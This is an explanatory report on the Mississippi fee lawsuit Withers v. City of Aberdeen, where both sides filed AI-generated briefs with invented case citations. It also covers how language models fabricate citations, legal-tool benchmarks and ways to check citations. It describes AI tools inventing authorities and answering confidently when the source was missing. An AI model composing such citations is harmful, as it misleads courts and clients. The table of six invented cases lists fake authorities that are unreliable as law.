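# Withers v. City of Aberdeen: the Mississippi lawsuit in which both sides filed false citations produced by AI

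## The fee dispute, the people in it and the trial that was cancelled

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* is a lawsuit over unpaid legal fees in the federal trial court for the Northern District of Mississippi. On 8 June 2026 Senior Judge Sharion Aycock fined all four lawyers in the case, two on each side, and removed them from it because briefs from both sides cited court decisions that do not exist. The lawyers admitted that the references came from AI tools and that nobody had checked them. Such tools compose text from patterns in other text, and can produce convincing references to decisions that no court made. Lawyers call these hallucinated citations, and this report also calls them false citations.

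Much of the press coverage led with a cancelled trial. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* listed the pause in the case, the cancellation and the removal of the lawyers together, as if Aycock had done all three at once. Legal Cheek's *US judge stops case after lawyers on both sides cite AI-hallucinated cases* (2026) opened similarly. A reader could easily conclude that a trial was under way in June, or that the judge threw out the result of one.

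According to the *Sanctions Order* of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, the primary record, Aycock questioned the lawyers at a hearing on 20 January 2026. She then stayed the case, meaning that she put it on hold, and took the trial planned for 23 March off the calendar. Her order does not mention whether a jury was to sit. No trial had taken place by June, so there was none to void. That month she punished the lawyers and extended the stay by 60 days.

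In *Judge Cancels Trial After Both Sides Submitted Filings With AI Hallucinations*, on the legal website FindLaw, O'Neal made a different mistake, describing the hold itself as a punishment for the filings. Aycock's stated reason for continuing it was that Withers and the City had just lost their lawyers and needed time to hire new ones.

### A solar project and a bill for $850,000

The plaintiff, Tom Withers III, is a lawyer from Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and the defendant is a small city in Monroe County, Mississippi. The fullest account of their dispute is in the *Ruling and Order* (2024) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, issued early in the case. As is usual at that stage, the judge took Withers's allegations as true for the purposes of his ruling, so what follows is largely Withers's version.

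In 2012 Aberdeen's aldermen signed a contract with Ewing Solar Corporation to obtain solar power. Four years later the City hired a lawyer, Walter Howard Zinn Jr., as special counsel to help complete the project. Zinn brought in Withers as special counsel for Ewing Solar. Withers was to earn $300 an hour, the same rate as Zinn, plus an initial retainer of $5,000. The City never secured the financing, and the aldermen voted to end the relationship with Ewing Solar. When Withers asked the City for his fees in 2019, it refused to pay and rescinded its contract with Zinn.

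Withers sued for breach of contract in October 2023, asking for $850,000. He said he had spent more than 1,000 hours over more than five years working on the City's development plans. At $300 an hour, 1,000 hours would come to $300,000, about a third of that sum. The local news site Mississippi Free Press (2026) described the unpaid work as legal work "in another case", but the Louisiana ruling describes work on an energy project.

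Withers wanted the City to pay him for work that, according to the contract, he did for a company. Judge Brian Jackson, who had the case in Louisiana, wrote that he had seen no contract between Withers and the City, and no sign that the City had ever communicated with Withers. That is awkward for Withers, but Jackson was deciding only whether a Louisiana court had power over a Mississippi city. When Aycock removed the lawyers a year and a half later, no court had decided whether the City owed Withers anything.

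### Transfer, default and who had to pay for it

A court can generally bind an out-of-state defendant only if the defendant has some meaningful connection with the state where the court sits. Aberdeen had no business, employees or bank accounts in Louisiana. Jackson could therefore dismiss the suit, which would let Withers sue again elsewhere, or send it to a court that did have power over the City. On 18 December 2024 he sent it to the Northern District of Mississippi. He announced a dismissal in the opening paragraph of his ruling, but the formal order at the end transfers the case, and that order took effect.

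In Mississippi, the clerk of the court soon recorded an "entry of default" against the City. A clerk can do this when a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit as the rules require, and the plaintiff can then go on to win without anyone having tested the claim. But a judge can set the entry aside and let the defendant fight the case. Aycock did so for the City, as she had for two defendants in an unrelated dispute, *Kamal v. Swinnea Enterprise, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2024).

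On 24 October 2025 Aycock awarded Withers reasonable fees and expenses for the time his side had spent obtaining the default and then defending it. She ordered the City's lawyers, not the City, to pay. The award covered only that work and had nothing to do with the $850,000, although the summary in Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* could leave the impression that it was for winning the case.

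The award set off a second argument. Withers's side filed an accounting of what it had spent, and the City's side filed a motion calling the amount unreasonable. The brief supporting that motion cited three of the six invented decisions in this case. It was filed in the City's name, although the City itself did not have to pay the award.

### The four lawyers

Each side had one lawyer from outside Mississippi and one from inside it because of the court's admission rules. A lawyer who has not been admitted to practise before a federal court needs special permission to appear there. Permission for a single case is called *pro hac vice*, roughly "for this occasion". The Northern District of Mississippi requires a lawyer appearing this way to work with a resident lawyer, known as local counsel, who shares responsibility for the case.

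| | Out-of-state lawyer, who drafted the briefs | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|
| For Withers | Kathleen Wilson, who practises alone in Louisiana | Shauncey Ridgeway, of the firm Christian & Small |
| For the City | Kathryn Williams, partner in a Texas firm | Mark McClinton, of a two-lawyer firm in New Albany, Mississippi |

According to O'Neal, Wilson filed the suit in Louisiana in 2023. When the case moved to Mississippi, she needed *pro hac vice* admission to stay on it, and Ridgeway sponsored her. McClinton did the same for Williams. Wilson and Williams, called the "drafting lawyers" below, wrote the three briefs with the help of AI. Neither woman's local counsel knew she had used it.

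The Mississippi Free Press pointed out that Aycock accused neither Withers nor the City of wrongdoing. Withers is a lawyer, but he did not represent himself in this case.

### Briefs, citations and why an invented one matters

A party that wants a judge to do something files a motion and a brief, which is a written argument for why the law entitles the party to what it wants. The Mississippi court calls the brief a memorandum. The other side then files a brief in opposition. Most of what a judge knows about the legal arguments in a civil case comes from these documents.

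The most important motion in this case was the City's request for summary judgment, filed on 5 November 2025. Summary judgment decides all or part of a case without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about any important fact. If the City had won, there might have been nothing left to try in March. Both the City's brief and Withers's opposition contained false citations, and Aycock later wrote in the sanctions order that she could not resolve the motion because of them.

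Briefs cite earlier decisions because, under the doctrine of precedent, an American court must follow what the courts above it have decided on the same question. Other courts' decisions are not binding, but a judge may find them persuasive. Decisions of the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, bind both Aycock and Jackson. In a contract dispute like this one, a federal judge must also normally apply state law as the state's highest court has explained it.

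In his ruling in the Louisiana court, Jackson took the legal test from a 2002 Fifth Circuit decision. He then reviewed several cases in which hiring a lawyer in another state had given that state's courts power over the client. In one, the City of Tulsa, Oklahoma, had to defend a suit in Georgia over the fees of a law firm there. Jackson decided that these cases were too different to govern this one. Tulsa had approached the Georgia firm itself and knew that most of the work would take place in Georgia, whereas Aberdeen had never been in touch with Withers. Jackson also faulted Withers's brief for citing no authority for his position beyond the text of a Louisiana statute.

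A false citation is worse than a typing error. Jackson could distinguish the Tulsa case only because it was real and had facts he could read and compare. If a decision is invented, the judge and the other side have nothing to examine, and they may spend a good deal of time discovering that it doesn't exist.

The citation is what is supposed to let them look. It works as an address. Aycock's US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) listed the references she could not find, and one of them, from the City's summary judgment brief, was *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971). It breaks down as follows:

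- *Miller v. City of Greenville* gives the names of the two sides.
- 243 is the volume number.
- So. 2d is the series of books, here the second series of the *Southern Reporter*, which prints decisions of the appeal courts of Mississippi and some neighbouring states.
- 81 is the page on which the decision begins.
- 83 is the page that is supposed to support the point in the brief.
- Miss. 1971 gives the court and the year. "Miss." on its own means the Supreme Court of Mississippi.

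The decision does not exist, though the citation is otherwise in order. The choice of court makes this worse, because a real ruling by Mississippi's highest court on Mississippi contract law would be close to the best authority a party could offer Aycock.

Many decisions of federal trial courts never appear in printed volumes. Lawyers cite these by docket number, the number the court gives each case, and often by a number from the commercial database Westlaw, abbreviated WL. The docket number of the Withers case is 1:24-CV-218-SA-RP, where 24 is the year the Mississippi court opened its file, CV stands for civil and SA are Aycock's initials. A made-up reference can also imitate these numbers. To check a reference, a lawyer has to look the decision up, usually in a research database with a citator, a service that shows whether a decision exists and whether later courts still follow it.

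### What a signature promises

The duty to check citations comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts. Anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule does not mention AI, but it applies to papers prepared with it. It also does not distinguish between the person who wrote a brief and the person who only signed it. The drafting lawyer and local counsel both signed each of the three briefs, so all four lawyers were in trouble.

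A judge who finds a breach of Rule 11 can impose a sanction, meaning a penalty for misconduct, such as a fine or removal from the case. Courts also have an inherent power, apart from any written rule, to punish abuse of their own process. Using that power ordinarily requires a finding of bad faith, meaning that the lawyer disregarded a duty knowingly or deliberately rather than through carelessness. Aycock would eventually use this distinction to separate the drafting lawyers from local counsel.

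The judge had to hear the lawyers before punishing any of them, so she issued an order to show cause, which required all four to explain why the court should not punish them. The order set a hearing for 6 January 2026, which she later moved to 20 January.

The timeline below follows the sanctions order, except for the first two dates, which come from the Louisiana ruling. Aycock gave an exact date for only one of the three briefs. The court received the other two between that date and her order to show cause.

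| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Withers sues the City in federal court in Louisiana. |
| 18 December 2024 | Jackson transfers the case to Mississippi. |
| 24 October 2025 | Aycock awards Withers his costs of the default and makes the City's lawyers pay them. |
| 5 November 2025 | The City asks for summary judgment, with a brief that contains one false citation. |
| 5 November to 10 December 2025 | Withers opposes the motion (two false citations), and the City challenges his accounting of fees (three). |
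| 10 December 2025 | Aycock orders all four lawyers to show cause. |
| 20 January 2026 | The lawyers appear at the hearing and apologise. Afterwards Aycock stays the case and cancels the trial of 23 March. |
| 8 June 2026 | Aycock sanctions the lawyers and keeps the stay in place for 60 days. |
| 7 August 2026 | Deadline for new lawyers to appear, or for Withers to tell the court that he will represent himself. |

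## How AI tools put six false citations into three briefs

The City's two briefs cited four invented decisions between them, and Withers's opposition to summary judgment cited two. The table lists the parts of each citation, as given in the sanctions order from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. "Printed" means a citation to the *Southern Reporter*, and "database" means a citation by docket and Westlaw number.

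| Party | Brief | Invented case | Supposed court and date | Reference | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | For summary judgment | *Miller v. City of Greenville* | Mississippi Supreme Court, 1971 | 243 So. 2d 81, 83 | Printed |
| City | Against Withers's accounting of fees | *Riley v. City of Tupelo* | Northern District of Mississippi, 18 May 2023 | No. 1:20-CV-186-GHD-DAS, 2023 WL 3568661, at 3 | Database |
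| City | Against Withers's accounting of fees | *Buckner v. Walker* | Northern District of Mississippi, 28 June 2022 | No. 1:19-CV-146-SA-DAS, 2022 WL 2318582, at 4 | Database |
| City | Against Withers's accounting of fees | *Harris v. City of Grenada* | Northern District of Mississippi, 22 December 2021 | No. 3:18-CV-158-DMB-RP, 2021 WL 6062574, at 7 | Database |
| Withers | Against summary judgment | *City of Grenada v. Harrelson* | Mississippi Court of Appeals, 2012 | 84 So. 3d 35, 38 | Printed |
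| Withers | Against summary judgment | *Crittendon v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* | Mississippi Supreme Court, 2012 | 99 So. 3d 751, 755 | Printed |

The false citations are good imitations. Four of the six have a Mississippi city as a party, which suits a dispute with Aberdeen. In all three database references, the docket number dates the lawsuit to three years before the supposed decision, and the Westlaw number starts with the year of that decision. The docket number of *Buckner v. Walker* contains Aycock's initials, SA, so the City's brief offered her an invented ruling that appeared to be her own. Almost the only visible flaw is that the three database references lack the asterisk that lawyers put before a Westlaw page number. Aycock uses the asterisk elsewhere in her order, but the omission could as easily be the court's typing error as the AI tool's mistake.

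The lawyers made more than six errors in total. After the order to show cause, Withers's side checked every citation it had filed since the case reached Mississippi and gave the court a chart of the results. Several of its other filings had misrepresented the law, and the errors included a fake quotation. One of its two invented cases had also appeared in a separate filing. Wilson accepted responsibility for drafting all of these filings. Williams, for the City, conceded the four citations in the table, but Aycock's order mentions no similar audit of the City's other papers, so the count of four false citations to two is weak evidence of which side was more careless.

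### A drafting program and a research tool

Wilson used "First Drafts", a program that writes legal documents with AI. At the January hearing, she said she had been using it for about six months, including for filings in other cases. The program generated a brief with the authorities already cited, and she filed it without checking them.

Williams used AI to find authorities for briefs she was drafting. She said her firm avoided "open-ended" AI and had acquired software for its own legal research from a Houston designer it came across at a training course. She did not name the product. The firm had been using it for 90 days when Aycock issued the order to show cause.

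Williams gave Aycock two accounts of what this software covered, and Aycock believed the first. Williams first said that the designer had built it for the places where her firm usually practised, and that these did not include Mississippi. She generally worked in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and had never had another Mississippi case. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said that the tool was meant to give regional results and that Mississippi was certainly in the region.

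All four of the City's false citations are to courts in Mississippi, but this is only weak evidence that the errors arose because the City's tool had no Mississippi decisions to draw on. A tool with that gap would be expected to make such errors, yet Wilson's program also produced false Mississippi citations, and nobody has suggested that it had the same gap.

AI software made for lawyers has failed in other cases too, although Williams's remark about "open-ended" AI suggests that her firm thought such software was safer than a general chatbot. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes a lawyer at the large firm Morgan & Morgan who uploaded draft motions to the firm's in-house AI system and told it to "add more case law". The system added fake cases. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists a New York filing in which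 a firm reportedly cited a fictitious case and misattributed quotations after using Harvey, a platform for lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn used it to examine 114 American cases involving lawyers for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* The tool was identifiable in only 34 of them, including 18 that involved ChatGPT, six that involved a Westlaw product and three that involved a Lexis product. A year later Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 such cases in the same database. Of the 117 that named a tool, about half mentioned ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many lawyers use each product without incident, so these counts cannot show which is riskier.

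### How a language model composes a citation to nothing

Aycock's order does not describe how First Drafts or Williams's software worked internally. The explanation below covers how language models, the kind of AI that generates text, work in general, and it may not fit either product in every detail.

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Suppose a model is drafting a paragraph about a Mississippi city's contracts and reaches the point where a lawyer would cite authority. It produces a case name because one usually follows in the text it learned from. After "v. City of", the name of a Mississippi town is likely. Then come a volume number, "So. 2d" or "So. 3d" (the usual reporter series for Mississippi cases), a page, a court and a year that suits the series. Each piece fits the pieces before it, but no step requires the decision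 to exist.

False citations often contain real fragments, which make them more convincing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder of 636 academic references from two ChatGPT models. The fabricated references often paired real authors' names with invented titles. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit recalled a fictional case in a 2023 New York brief that listed one of her colleagues among the judges who had decided it.

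The two sides in Aberdeen also cited cases with similar names. The City cited *Harris v. City of Grenada*, and Withers cited *City of Grenada v. Harrelson*. Two tools that made up case names from likely parties could well produce similar ones, though a single pair may be a coincidence.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why a model can get the format right and the facts wrong. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, which a model learns from enough text, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be worked out from other text. In a legal citation, the order of volume, series and page is a pattern, but whether page 81 of volume 243 holds a case called *Miller* is an arbitrary fact. A model can reproduce that fact reliably only if it appeared in the training text. That text also doesn't label statements as true or false.

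The paper behind that post, which has the same title, is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). It turns the argument into a lower limit on errors. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and ask which are which. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The paper proves that

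error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. It should be even smaller for citations, because a case has only one correct volume and page but a vast number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps it small.

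If the model sorts no better than chance, it gets half the pile wrong, and the formula then implies that nearly all of its output is false. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would avoid false statements, but only by failing to imitate its training text, which makes δ large.

The paper also estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The legal equivalent of a birthday that appears once is an unprinted trial court decision that hardly anyone has cited since. The three decisions in the City's brief about fees are supposedly of this kind.

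All this concerns the first stage of training. Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors, but OpenAI argues that the tests they usually use encourage guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has no chance.

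OpenAI illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts the older model ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

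A request for a legal brief also pushes an AI tool to supply citations. The instruction in the Morgan & Morgan case, "Add more case law", gave the tool no natural way to leave a blank.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Both positions can be true, since a model that declines fails to give the right answer but does not add a false case to a brief.

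### What a database of real decisions can fix

The usual remedy in legal software is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of real decisions and gives the passages it finds to the language model along with the user's question. The model writes its answer from those passages. It can take a citation from an actual document, which removes much of the need to compose one. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* noted that leading research services promoted these products as giving "hallucination-free" citations.

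Even with retrieval, a model still writes the answer. It may mistake a party's argument for the court's ruling, or cite a real decision for a point that the decision does not support. If the collection does not cover the relevant court, the search returns nothing or something merely similar, and the model may answer anyway. In *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of legal research tools by the benchmarking company Vals AI, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not find a particular judgment or law and then answered from what it had learned in training. The graders gave some of these answers partial credit.

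Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured how models behave when the right authority is missing. The test used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits the court's short statement of what that case held, and the model must pick the missing statement from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages by replacing the correct statement with a similar one from another case.

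Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the ordinary version of the test, where the right answer is always listed. Demir also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, still chose a wrong holding 30% of the time. It also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was listed.

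The test was multiple-choice, so the models could not invent cases. The six text-generating models were inexpensive and ran on low reasoning settings, and stronger models may do better. Still, the test resembles Williams's situation as she first described it. If her software worked by retrieval and held no Mississippi decisions, the right response to a question about Mississippi law was to report that it had none.

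### Measured error rates

The best-known figures on AI hallucination in legal research are now mainly of historical interest. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found that each hallucinated more than 17% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the study's range as 17% to 33%. An earlier study by the same Stanford group found rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on legal questions. *Hallucination-Free?* compared the legal tools with GPT-4, which was several generations old by the time Wilson and Williams filed their briefs.

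In the more recent Vals AI test, in July 2025, three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 questions on American law, which law firms had supplied with model answers. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. According to the website Xira, the legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers scored 71%.

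An answer could lose marks for any incorrect element, or for leaving out something in the model answer, so those figures do not mean that a fifth of the citations were false. The graders marked the cited sources separately, and on that measure the legal products beat ChatGPT by an average of six points. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score did not fall.

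The results also provide little evidence about the most widely used tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent and that the rules let any company withdraw its product before publication. Vals AI acknowledges that it did not test the search for sources to support a particular argument. Someone writing a brief needs that kind of search, and it is where the false citations in Aberdeen arose.

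*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested something closer to that task. The researchers gave eight ChatGPT models, released between 2023 and 2025, 92 prompts to draft documents like those that had got people into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case.

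| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 version | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is surprising if one expects each new model to be more reliable. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document and cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. They didn't count false quotations or misdescribed cases, so the true error rates are higher. The study covers models only up to late 2025.

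A small error rate per citation can produce a much larger chance of error per brief, because a brief contains many citations. If a brief has 20 citations and each is false independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is about 22% at an error rate of 1.23%, and about 74% at 6.57%. In practice errors probably cluster, so fewer briefs would contain false citations, but those that did would contain more of them.

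### Invented cases and misused real ones

An invented decision is the easiest of these errors to describe and usually the easiest to expose. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five types:

- a citation that leads to no case at all
- a real citation under the wrong case name
- a page number that does not support the point
- a quotation whose words do not appear in the decision
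- a real case that does not stand for what the brief says it does

Their example of a wrong name is a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the reporter prints *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The six citations in Aberdeen could belong to either of the first two types. Aycock called the cases nonexistent but did not record whether a different decision appears at 84 So. 3d 35 or any of the other cited locations.

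Even an accurate citation may not support a lawyer's claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a statute that governs the case and a judge's dissent are both real, but they support different kinds of claims.

Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements attributed to real cases. The brief before her court, for example, contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. It claimed that a 1983 decision had reversed the type of penalty that the decision actually upheld.

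The available counts do not show that these subtler errors have become more common than invention. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025, ranks fabricated citations as the most common error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. The order was the same among the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database on 30 May 2026, of which 42 involved something invented, usually a case, 28 a misrepresented source, and 14 a false quotation. According to Demir, the database held 2,203 matters by October, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

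So invented cases are still the most common type in courts' published decisions. Elrod may still be right about the briefs that lawyers file, because many misdescriptions of real cases must go unnoticed. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read a real case to see that a brief has misdescribed it. The types also tend to occur together. In 30 of those 50 entries, the court found both invented material and a distortion of something real. Withers's side found the same mixture when it checked all his filings.

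## Checking citations before a brief is filed

A search for the case names would have exposed all six false citations in Aberdeen. It would have missed the misdescribed law and the fake quotation that Withers's side later found in its other filings, because such errors can accompany the name of a real case. A full check therefore requires answering five questions about every citation, starting with the quickest.

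| Question | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Free sources | Paid sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | Invented cases | Real cases cited for something they don't say | CourtListener, Google Scholar, Justia | Westlaw, Lexis |
| Does the reference lead to it? | Wrong numbers, and invented cases placed at a real case's address | The same | Caselaw Access Project, OpenJurist | Westlaw for WL numbers; PACER, the federal courts' online record system, for docket numbers |
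| Does it say what the brief claims? | Misdescribed rulings, or a dissent presented as the ruling | Decisions that a higher court later reversed | The full opinion on any of these sites | The same, with editors' notes |
| Is each quotation exact? | Invented or altered wording | Accurate words taken out of context | A text search of the opinion | The same |
| Is it still good law? | Decisions that a court has reversed or overruled | Changes that the service has not yet recorded | Lists of later decisions that cite the case, which the lawyer must read | The citators KeyCite (Westlaw) and Shepard's (Lexis) |

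The first two questions need separate answers because a reference can lead to the wrong case. A lawyer therefore has to compare the case name as well as the volume and page. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made AI citations notorious in 2023, the lawyers cited an invented decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Elrod noted in her *Fletcher* opinion that the volume and page they gave belonged to a different case. One page can also hold several decisions. The Caselaw Access Project, a free archive that finds cases by volume and page, lists both *South Mississippi Electric Power Ass'n v. Pryor* and *Murphy v. State* at *246 So 2D 920*.

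*Fletcher* also shows how much a check can miss if it only confirms that the cited cases exist. The brief attributed 15 of its 16 fabricated quotations to court decisions and one to the opponent's brief. The 15 were spread over nine real decisions, all available free on CourtListener, and four of them were attributed to one US Supreme Court case, *Fox v. Vice*. A search for the case names would have found all nine decisions, but a search of the opinions for the quoted words would have found none of the 15 quotations.

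Checking what a decision says takes longer, because the lawyer has to read the decision and not just its citation. The *Fletcher* brief cited *Edwards v. General Motors* on how an appeals court should review penalties that a judge imposes without notice or a hearing. According to Elrod, *Edwards* does not mention that standard of review, penalties imposed on a judge's own initiative, or a lack of notice or a hearing.

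Reading a summary of a case is no substitute for reading the case. Heather Hersh, the lawyer who signed the *Fletcher* brief, blamed her errors on case summaries on free websites. The judges checked the summaries on the sites she named and found none of the false quotations there. Summaries still carry risks. Justia, a free legal website, warns that AI helped write some of its case summaries and data, and tells readers to read the full case.

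Citations copied from a research service need checking too. Counsel Stack, one of the services in the Vals AI test, has a free page for *Stack v. Harris* (1970), a Mississippi Supreme Court case. The page's copyable citation ends in "(Mich. 1970)", but "Mich." is the abbreviation for Michigan.

### A printed citation: *Miller v. City of Greenville*

The City's brief for summary judgment cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, 243 So. 2d 81, 83 (Miss. 1971). The quickest way to test this citation is to see which case begins on page 81. OpenJurist's *243 So. 2d*, a free list of the decisions in that volume, shows *Succession of Plummer*, a 1970 Louisiana inheritance case, on that page. Another unrelated case, *Rowell v. Fidelity & Casualty Co. of New York*, begins on page 83, where the passage supporting the City's argument was supposed to be.

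The case might still be real and its numbers mistyped, so the next step is to search for the name. OpenJurist lists 436 opinions in the volume, and none is *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Four have a party named Miller: *Canal Authority v. Miller*, *Miller v. Miller*, *Miller v. State* and *City of Naples v. Miller*. The Mississippi Supreme Court decided *Miller v. State* in 1971, so a lawyer who only glanced at the search results could mistake it for confirmation.

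The list may have gaps, as it shows nothing between pages 660 and 820. Searching by court and year is another check. Justia's *Supreme Court of Mississippi Decisions 1971* doesn't include *Miller v. City of Greenville* either, but that proves little because it also omits two 1971 decisions that OpenJurist lists, *City of Starkville v. Thompson* and *Crawford v. City of Pascagoula*. Justia's list does include a real case from that year about an agency of the City of Aberdeen, *Urban Renewal Agency v. Tackett*.

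The strongest evidence against *Miller* is that its citation leads to a different case and no search finds the name anywhere else. Aycock could not find it, and the City's lawyers admitted that they could not verify it against published decisions. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme for classifying citation errors, *Miller* is a real citation with the wrong case name. These checks take a few minutes and cost nothing.

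*Plummer* can also illustrate the last question in the table, whether a decision is still good law. Its later history appears to be the Supreme Court of Louisiana's one-sentence opinion in *Succession of Plummer* (10 March 1971): "On the facts found by the Court of Appeal, the result is correct." The higher court let the outcome stand without endorsing the reasoning, which matters to anyone who wants to cite that reasoning. A citator is meant to bring up later rulings like this one, which a lawyer could not find by reading only the first decision.

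### A database citation: *Harris v. City of Grenada*

The City's brief about fees cited *Harris v. City of Grenada* as a ruling that the Northern District of Mississippi issued on 22 December 2021, with docket number 3:18-CV-158-DMB-RP and Westlaw number 2021 WL 6062574. The citation doesn't refer to a printed volume, but a lawyer can search for the name, the docket number and the Westlaw number.

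Every part of the docket number is plausible, so someone who knew the court well could examine it and see nothing wrong. The opening 3 indicates the division of the court and is correct for Grenada. Chief Judge Mills of the same court decided a real suit against that city, *Mullen v. City of Grenada, Miss* (2010), which was number 3:08CV28 in the Western Division. Law360 lists *Cooper v. Majestic Mississippi, LLC* (2018) as number 3:18-cv-00260, so the division's numbers for 2018 went well past 158, and some real lawsuit probably has that number. The letters DMB and RP match Judge Debra M. Brown and Magistrate Judge Roy Percy, whom the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lang v. Taylor* names in another case from the court.

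A search for *Harris v. City of Grenada* finds no case by that name, but it does find cases that partly match the City's citation. *Mullen* has the same defendant. *Harris v. Clay County, Mississippi* (2020) has the same surname, the same court (the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi) and a docket number from the same year, 1:18CV167.

The docket and Westlaw numbers are harder to check, because searches of the open web do not reveal which lawsuit has docket number 3:18-CV-158 or which document, if any, has Westlaw number 2021 WL 6062574. A lawyer can enter the docket number in PACER to see who the parties were and look for a ruling dated 22 December 2021. Checking the Westlaw number requires a Westlaw subscription.

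So the free search that exposed *Miller* leaves some doubt about *Harris*. Many real trial court decisions are also hard to find on free sites, so an empty result doesn't prove that a ruling was invented. Three of the City's four false citations were in this form. A lawyer who cannot open such a decision should leave it out of the brief, even if its details fit well.

### Why checking a sample is not enough

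A busy lawyer may be tempted to check a few citations and trust the rest. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with *n* citations has at least one false one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2% and a brief has 30 citations, the chance is about 45%. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular product. The table shows the chance for other values.

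| Chance that each citation is false | 10 citations | 30 citations | 60 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |

Suppose the lawyer checks ten of the 30 citations at random and corrects any that are false. If each of the other 20 has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that the brief still contains a false citation is about 33%, down from 45% before the check. A sensible lawyer who found a false citation among the ten would then check the rest, but there is a 27% chance that all ten are sound and at least one of the remaining 20 is false.

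If exactly one citation in the brief is false, a sample of ten has a one in three chance of including it. The City's brief for summary judgment contained one known false citation, *Miller*, on page 11.

All three false citations in the brief about fees were on page 4. Checking any one of them would have given a reviewer good reason to check everything else, but a spot check of other pages would have missed all three. Withers's two false citations were also close together, on pages 7 and 8 of his opposition.

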